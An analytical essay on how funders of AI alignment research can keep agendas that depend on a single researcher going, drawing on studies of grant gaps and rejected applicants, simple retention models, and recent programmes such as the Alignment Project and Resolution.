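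A project outside alignment research suggests that a lack of money can keep a project from hiring. Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting software, got $20,000 from the LTFF in late 2018. He applied again a few months later, writing that the first grant had let him be more ambitious, but that engineers were costly and he wanted to offer possible hires some security. Habryka recommended $70,000 so that Gooen could employ an engineer. The person, project and funder were the same, and the larger sum made a hire possible. Software engineers are much easier to find than people who can extend an unfamiliar theory, so the same money might have done less for Wentworth.

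Funders may also prefer projects that depend on one person. In the same round, Habryka worried that nobody worked full time on Metaculus, a forecasting website, because he thought such projects go much better with "one core champion". Metaculus had asked for $150,000, and he recommended $70,000, partly so that it could hire one. If grantmakers generally think this way, they will favour applicants whose agendas depend on one person and encourage other applicants to work the same way. But Habryka wanted Metaculus to hire its champion, and a project that can hire a leader can hire a replacement if that person leaves.

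AI safety via debate has had several kinds of funding at once. Joe Collman had grants to work on it, and Akbir Khan received the $55,000 for computing at University College London to run experiments on it. The agenda depended on neither grantee, but it was probably never at much risk, because OpenAI was also paying people to pursue it.

Alex Turner's career shows why good comparisons are rare. As a doctoral student in 2019, he studied how to stop an AI system from causing large side effects. EA Funds lists a further $30,000 for him in 2021 to formalise the same problem. His $220,000 grant was for interpretability and "shard theory", an account of how training shapes an AI system's values, and he then joined Google DeepMind. His interests changed along with his funding, so comparing the number of people around him at each stage would mean comparing different subjects.

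Agendas inside companies can also depend on one leader. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team of about 30 people in May 2024, within days of the resignations of its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike took up similar questions at Anthropic, much as an independent researcher might take an agenda to a new job. He had publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities, so the company's loss of interest may have been a cause of the resignations as well as a result. Company agendas are therefore less safe than their headcounts make them look, and may differ less from grant-funded agendas than they seem to. But the researchers OpenAI had trained could find jobs elsewhere, whereas a one-person agenda trains no one.

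### Applicants who just missed

Rejected applicants make a good comparison group if their applications were nearly as strong as the winners'. Some funders rank applications and fund them in order until the money runs out. The last application funded and the first one rejected are then almost equally strong, so a large difference in what happens to the two applicants afterwards probably comes from the grant.

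*The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) used this method on a Dutch scheme that helps young scientists work abroad. It found no significant effect on publications, citations, the number of co-authors or the chance of leaving academia. The result on co-authors is the most relevant here, because a grant that isolated its holder should have reduced their number. But these scientists belonged to universities or were joining them, so they had colleagues with or without the grant.

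The comparison gave a different result for a larger Dutch grant. Thijs Bol, a sociologist at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues followed applicants whose scores fell just above or just below the funding cutoff. The winners did better in later funding competitions, partly because the losers were less likely to apply for other grants, The Scientist reported. If alignment researchers react the same way, one rejection could end an agenda that another funder would have supported.

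In a study of more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in Canada and Europe, 26% of those who won early-career funding also won funding later, compared with 15% of those who were unsuccessful at first, according to Science|Business. The 11-point gap covers all applicants, including weak ones, so part of it must come from the winners being stronger applicants.

Individual grants made a much bigger difference in the former Soviet Union. After the state collapsed in 1991, public funding for science nearly disappeared, and some scientists were earning $7 a month. In 1993 George Soros's foundation offered $500, about a year's salary, to any basic scientist with at least three papers in approved journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) compared scientists who had just enough papers with those who had just too few. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists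 near the line, and kept people in science who would otherwise have left, especially outside Moscow. The published version (2017) also found that the effects were long-lasting.

Recipients had to certify in their applications that they intended to spend most of 1993 on the project. This was close to a grant for continuing a line of research, although the foundation could hardly check whether they did so. Recipients with the best papers got another $1,000 to divide among their research teams, and their own publications also increased. Ganguli could not tell whether the team money did more than the individual money, because each estimate applies to a different group of scientists.

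Ganguli argues that grants have little effect where scientists have other options and a large effect where money is scarce compared with the number of able people. Alignment researchers in 2019 were probably closer to the second situation, because theoretical work had few funders and few employers. Without a grant, some agendas would have had nobody working on them instead of one person. In those cases the grant kept a fragile agenda going, and did not cause the dependence in any sense that should worry a funder. This argument is weaker for people who, like Byrnes, were already doing the work unpaid, which Sempere suspected was common.

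The same comparison is possible for alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers published lists of applications that they had narrowly accepted or rejected, including one for a six-month stipend to continue independent research on detecting deception. They fictionalised the details to protect the applicants, so finding out what happened to each applicant would require the fund's own records.

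*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) tests whether grants change what scientists study by comparing grant recipients with rejected applicants and with similar scientists who never applied. Including the scientists who never applied helps because applying can itself change people's plans. A study of alignment grants using this design would count how many people were working on each applicant's agenda three years later. It would have to include applicants who gave up after a rejection, since those who try again are probably the strongest.

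The fund raised its standard in late 2022, which allows another comparison, between people it funded early that year and later applicants of the same quality whom it refused. But FTX collapsed at about the same time, so the later applicants also had fewer other sources of funding.

These comparisons would not show whether agendas do worse on individual grants than in universities, which is the complaint. Most people who narrowly miss an individual grant get another small grant, a job or nothing, rather than a university group. Following them would show only whether an individual grant is better than those alternatives.

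### Money that stops without warning

A sudden loss of funding is informative for the same reason as a sudden death, but it removes the money while the researcher remains.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied the NIH's main research grant, the R01, which usually lasts four or five years. Only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year. The economists studied only successful renewals, because even then the money can arrive late. Between 2005 and 2018, more than a fifth of renewed grants had a funding gap of over 30 days. The laboratories with gaps had been similar to the others beforehand, and the NIH had renewed the grants of both groups, so research quality should not explain later differences between them.

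The economists linked university payrolls to tax records and the census. In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of almost 40% that lasted at least five years. About half of the people affected seem to have left the country. The rise was 6.1 points for doctoral students and postdocs, and nearly all of the trainees who no longer had US jobs also published less. The professors' own employment did not change. Gaps of more than 90 days had no larger effect than shorter ones, so laboratories struggled to cover even a month or two.

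When its only grant lapses, a laboratory can therefore lose the people who would have continued its work, but the university usually keeps the professor who started it. The agenda then depends on the professor more than before. An independent researcher in the same position has no university salary and may have to leave first.

In laboratories with several R01s, the funding gaps had no effect on anyone's employment or earnings. One professor interviewed by Tham and colleagues said that a single grant leaves a laboratory "really exposed to the vagaries of the funding cycle". Another recalled a technician who had already started a new job by the time the money came. A second source of money protected people, and an independent researcher can have one even when a university group does not.

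This is the strongest available evidence that unreliable funding causes people to leave research, and the Soviet grants support it from the other direction. The evidence makes it hard to argue that sorting explains everything. But it points to unreliable money from a single source, which is common among individual grants but also occurs elsewhere. It also comes from biomedical laboratories, which have technicians and trainees to lose, and it measures jobs, not whether a line of research survives.

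No comparison in alignment research is as clean, but the FTX collapse could provide one. Some of the Future Fund's grantees had their money by November 2022 and others were still waiting for it, and often the only difference would have been how quickly the paperwork went through. Someone with the fund's records could compare how many people were working on each group's agendas a few years later, and whether the originators were still among them. If the unpaid agendas lost their originators much more often, the lack of funding would be a real cause of agendas stopping. If the paid agendas had gained no second contributor either, a year or so of secure money would not have been enough to make them less dependent on one person. FTX creditors' claims would blur the result, because some paid grantees may have been afraid to spend the money.

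## How to fund an agenda so that others can continue it

A funder supporting an agenda that depends on one person cannot wait for a study of the FTX grantees. It has to judge now whether the research should continue without its originator and, if so, find something to pay for that makes this possible.

### Whether the agenda should continue

Most agendas that begin on a small grant probably should not continue once the people who started them lose interest. A funder can therefore save money by waiting until the first or second renewal to pay for a successor. Suppose a fund supports twenty researchers on different agendas, each at Adam Shimi's rate of $60,000 a year. Adding a second researcher to every agenda would add $1.2 million a year and double the fund's spending. If the fund waits until renewal and finds four agendas worth continuing, it would spend an extra $240,000 a year.

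Oliver Habryka's trust in Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Turner as researchers would not justify paying a stranger to continue their work. A funder would need to evaluate the research itself, and a published critic of the agenda may be the best person to ask about it.

The funder should also find out who else is funding the work. OpenAI had staff working on debate and Anthropic had a team on sparse autoencoders, so finding a successor for an independent researcher on either subject would have done little to protect the agenda. Another useful sign is whether strangers have used the results, for instance by building on a definition or running a tool. If nobody has done so after four or five years, the funder should usually let the agenda end, perhaps after paying for a few months to write it up.

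### Six things to pay for

The costs below are rough. They use Shimi's stipend for independent researchers and leave out computing.

| Form of support | Rough cost | What it adds | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written account with open problems | $15,000–40,000, once | A way in for strangers | After a year, no outsider has tried a listed problem |
| Second paid researcher | $60,000 a year | Someone who already knows the work | The newcomer has published nothing without the originator after 18 months |
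| Overlap year | $120,000 for two stipends | Practice at directing the agenda | Near the end, the successor still asks what to do next |
| Longer grant | $180,000 promised over three years | Time for hard problems and for training somebody | Nobody else has joined by the second year |
| Small nonprofit | $600,000 or more a year | An employer that can replace people | The founder spends most of the time raising money |
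| University place | $50,000–62,500 a year for four or five years | A trained researcher with a degree | The thesis has moved to the supervisor's usual subject |

A written account is the cheapest option. The lower figure pays for three months of the originator's time, and the upper one is what the LTFF gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to rewrite their forum research for academics. The account should include failed attempts and results the originator doubts. Steven Byrnes's agenda is well documented and still depends on him, so a written account works better alongside funding for people to continue the work. In 2025, UK AISI published a series of research ideas on the Alignment Forum alongside a fund for people who wanted to work on them. It deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated. A smaller funder could set aside about $20,000 for the first outsider with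 a good plan for one of the problems.

A second researcher can easily become an assistant who carries out the originator's projects without choosing any. The funder can guard against this by asking that the newcomer choose and lead one project a year. Finding a second researcher may be harder than paying one, though alumni of mentorship programmes are an obvious place to look.

An overlap year suits a predictable departure, such as one at the end of a doctorate. It doesn't help when a company makes an offer and wants an answer within weeks. Research on inventors suggests that people learn to work together over several projects, so a year is probably the minimum. When there is no warning, a funder could pay the originator to answer questions for a few hours a month after the move, if the new employer allowed it. Five hours a month at $100 an hour would cost $6,000 a year.

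A longer grant need not cost more per year, but the funder gives up the chance to stop early. From October 2026, UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, will put its money for government priorities into larger and longer-term investments, partly to spare applicants paperwork, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*. For an independent researcher, a cheaper arrangement would be a promise of one year's notice before the money stops. But a long grant that pays only the person who started an agenda funds more years of work that depends on that person, as happened during Byrnes's four years at Astera.

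The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, received a grant of $1.25 million over two years in November 2022, according to a copy of the funder's record in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. New organisations may now need much more. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that two former Google researchers had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, to start Sampura Research, which aims to combine human and AI judges to check AI systems. Unlike an individual grantee, a nonprofit can advertise for a replacement when somebody leaves, but the agenda's originator often becomes its director and has less time for research.

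A university place requires a professor willing to supervise the subject. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $153,820 for alignment research by professor Clark Barrett and one student, Scott Viteri (Longterm Wiki, *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (Barrett and Viteri)*). An agenda's originator who has no university post could advise such a student informally. The student would still answer to the professor and could change topic, and a funder that forbade changing topic would put off the best applicants.

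### What a second or third person buys

If each person on an agenda has a 60% chance of still working on it in five years, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of n people remains is 1 − 0.4ⁿ. That is 60% for one person, 84% for two and 94% for three. At $60,000 a year, each person costs up to $300,000 over the five years.

The second person therefore adds 24 percentage points to the chance that somebody is left in five years, for $300,000, and the third adds about 10 points for another $300,000. If continuity were the only benefit, the second person would be worth hiring for a funder who valued having somebody left at $1.25 million or more ($300,000 divided by 0.24). The threshold for the third is about $3.1 million. These thresholds are too high, because the extra people also do research in the meantime.

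They are also too lenient because colleagues' departures are not independent. People on the same agenda often share a funder, so one funding refusal can remove them all. A company may hire them together. A result that shows the approach can't work gives all of them a reason to leave, and each departure makes the work less attractive to those who remain.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that some shared cause removes everyone within five years. If each person's overall chance of staying is still 60%, their chance of staying when no such event happens must be 75% (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6).

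| People | Independent departures | With a 20% shared risk | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | $300,000 |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | $600,000 |
| 3 | 94% | 79% | $900,000 |

The chance cannot rise above 80%, however many people the funder adds. The second person now adds 15 percentage points, and the third adds fewer than 4, which raises the third person's threshold to $8 million. In general, if ρ is the correlation between two people's decisions to stay, the second adds 24 × (1 − ρ) percentage points. A funder may therefore do better to lower ρ, for instance by finding the second researcher a different employer or source of money, than to hire a third person.

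The founding of Resolution, a large nonprofit for alignment research, is a case of linked departures. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, decided to leave and return to California for family reasons (*Reflections on AISI*). Other members of the institute's Alignment Team left with him, and in June 2026 they started the new organisation, then called Sequent, with the leaders of Timaeus, including Jesse Hoogland. Clark (2026) described the plan in *Import AI 461* as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. Anyone who had assumed that the team's members would leave independently of one another would have overestimated how secure their research was at the institute. But the research may be better off, because the people who left can continue it as a group.

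The simple formula also assumes that nobody replaces a person who leaves. A 60% chance of staying for five years means about a 10% chance of leaving each year. If the funder always finds and trains a replacement within the year, an agenda with two people fails only when both leave in the same year. If departures are independent, it has about a 95% chance of lasting five years. That is slightly better than three people without replacements, and it costs roughly as much as two. Replacing people this quickly may not be possible for work like Kosoy's, which takes a newcomer far longer than a year to learn.

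Finally, someone who stays on an agenda may not be able to lead it. If the second person has only a 50% chance of being able to lead it, the 84% falls to 72%.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which the same team ran, is the largest recent programme that independent researchers could apply to on the same terms as universities. It opened in July 2025 with contributions from governments, companies and philanthropies. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It accepted about 7.5% of applications, compared with 37.4% at the LTFF in 2022 and early 2023.

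Total funding came to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project, or about ten times Shimi's grant. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and most of that range is enough to pay more than one person. The three projects that the institute chose to describe all had an organisation behind them: LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; a group led by economists at Yale and MIT; and a pair of Stanford professors.

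The terms help continuity in one way, by giving each project a "research sponsor" from the institute who gets to know it as part of the job and could at least explain it to a successor. Each shortlisted applicant spent about four weeks improving the proposal with the sponsor, and UK AISI's *How to apply* allows for check-in meetings after the award. The institute judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, but none of these criteria covers who could carry on the work afterwards. The required final report covers findings, deliverables and impact, and adding a list of open problems would take almost no extra work.

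The payment terms are hard on individuals. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can wait a month for its money, but someone who left a job to do the research may not be able to. Grants from the Canadian part of the programme are also short. CIFAR, the research organisation that runs it, gave four projects $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second.

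Grantees cannot count on another round either. In February 2026 the British government said that a second round would open that summer (DSIT, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By August the institute was saying on the programme's website that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project*). It gave no reason, so the departures to Resolution may be unrelated. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Some of that could pay for a new round, but a researcher whose grant ends before then will need other funding.

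### Grants with an office attached

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, tries to solve the isolation of small grantees by offering workspace in San Francisco and Berlin along with funding and computing. Typical grants are $30,000 to $100,000, according to the institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. The institute strongly prefers people who will work on site, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. The latest deadline was 31 October 2026, and review takes about three months.

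A place in this office is a cheap way to give an independent researcher colleagues, but they may know little about the agenda. The current call covers community-owned computing, ways for people and AI systems to coordinate, and AI-driven work in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Someone studying natural abstractions would probably find good colleagues there, but nobody to continue the work. To see whether the office is helping, a funder could ask after six months whether anyone else there has worked on the grantee's problem.

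Foresight also wants projects to use AI to automate work instead of asking for large team budgets. AI systems can already do much of a research assistant's work, including coding and some mathematics. But automation may leave an agenda more dependent on its originator, because the assistant who might have grown into a successor is never hired. The founders of Resolution, who are betting heavily on automated research, say current systems lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Until AI systems have that judgement, someone has to learn it from the originator to be able to continue the agenda.

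### More organisations

Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023, soon after founding Apollo Research, that alignment needed more organisations because the existing ones could not hire all the capable people who applied. He guessed that there were two to twenty times as many capable people as places. The low figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the high figure was for people who would need up to half a year and good mentoring. He had no firm method for the estimate, and he admitted that founding a new organisation biased him.

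He proposed that two to five people work together for about half a year on independent funding, and start an organisation only if they got on and found a good agenda. Funders could offer a standard package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, covering salaries, computing and an office. For a group of five, that comes to between $500,000 and $1.5 million. He thought failure would do little harm, because the staff could join other organisations and many would otherwise have done no alignment work.

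People objected that the field was short of good agendas and of people able to lead them. Hobbhahn replied that junior researchers could learn to lead, and that a new group could spend its first year extending somebody else's agenda. A young organisation looking for work is therefore well placed to take over an agenda whose originator wants to leave. Hobbhahn named Hoogland's work on how neural networks learn as worth more than $500,000 for a year. That work became an organisation, Timaeus, which later became part of Resolution. One success that he picked himself doesn't show how often such funding succeeds.

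EA Funds makes a similar case for the Transformative AI Fund. It argues that there are many fellowships and courses for finding and training people, but much less help for anyone starting an organisation. It cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, which would make good recipients scarcer than money. It also thinks more people would become founders if early funding were reliable. The fund expects to make few grants above $300,000, so it could pay for a founder's first year but not for a team of five over several years.

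Coefficient Giving took the opposite approach with Resolution, granting it $160 million. Of this, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The total is more than four times what the LTFF gave away in nine years. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years. Each research director will have considerable freedom over the direction, culture and hiring of one area. Possible areas include agent foundations and heuristic arguments, so a small agenda could find a permanent home there.

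Resolution could replace a researcher much more easily than a single grantee could. But its list of research areas depends on which directors join, so an area may end when its director leaves. Coefficient Giving is also its only initial funder, and it described the grant as support for an organisation led by Irving. Resolution's founders concede that they may worsen the shortage of experienced people able to start other groups. They do not plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and those researchers are the most likely successors to the people who originated today's agendas. The grant includes a small budget for research elsewhere, which may help a little.

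Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that not every organisation or idea should grow. An agenda that needs two people could fare worse in an organisation that has to justify forty salaries.

### The case against paying for continuity

Training a successor takes time from the person whose ideas the funder wanted. If that person spends one day a week teaching, the agenda loses a fifth of the year's research, and the newcomer has to make up for that loss before the agenda gains anything. If the subject takes two years to learn, the agenda will progress more slowly for most of a typical grant. People who expect very capable AI within a few years have a good reason not to accept that, and might prefer to have all the research now and risk that nobody continues it.

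Funding an agenda for continuity also makes it harder to change course. If Byrnes had employed four neuroscientists when he turned to alignment in 2025, he would have had to lay them off, retrain them or persuade himself that the neuroscience still mattered. People are less likely to say that an agenda has failed when their salaries depend on it.

The most serious drawback of requiring applicants to name a successor is that it disadvantages unusual ideas. Applicants have to find somebody else who already believes in the idea, and the best unusual proposals may have no such person yet. Coefficient Giving's first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project of some students (*2025 Letter from the CEO*). A strict succession test might well have excluded it. Applicants could also pass such a test by naming a friend who had no intention of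 doing the work.

Companies are unlikely to take up research that funders refuse. When Irving left Google DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. After two years outside, he called this "a bad take", because the companies' safety work falls within a fairly narrow range of strategies. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, it similarly said that outside teams can explore ideas that do not fit any one organisation's plans, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. If large nonprofits hire mainly established researchers, a newcomer with an odd idea may have no option except an individual grant.

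A funder can avoid much of this by making a first grant without conditions about successors, then raising the question when the same person applies for a third or fourth year of funding. Some agendas would still end after a single grant, as Shimi's did, but the funder would have spent little on them.
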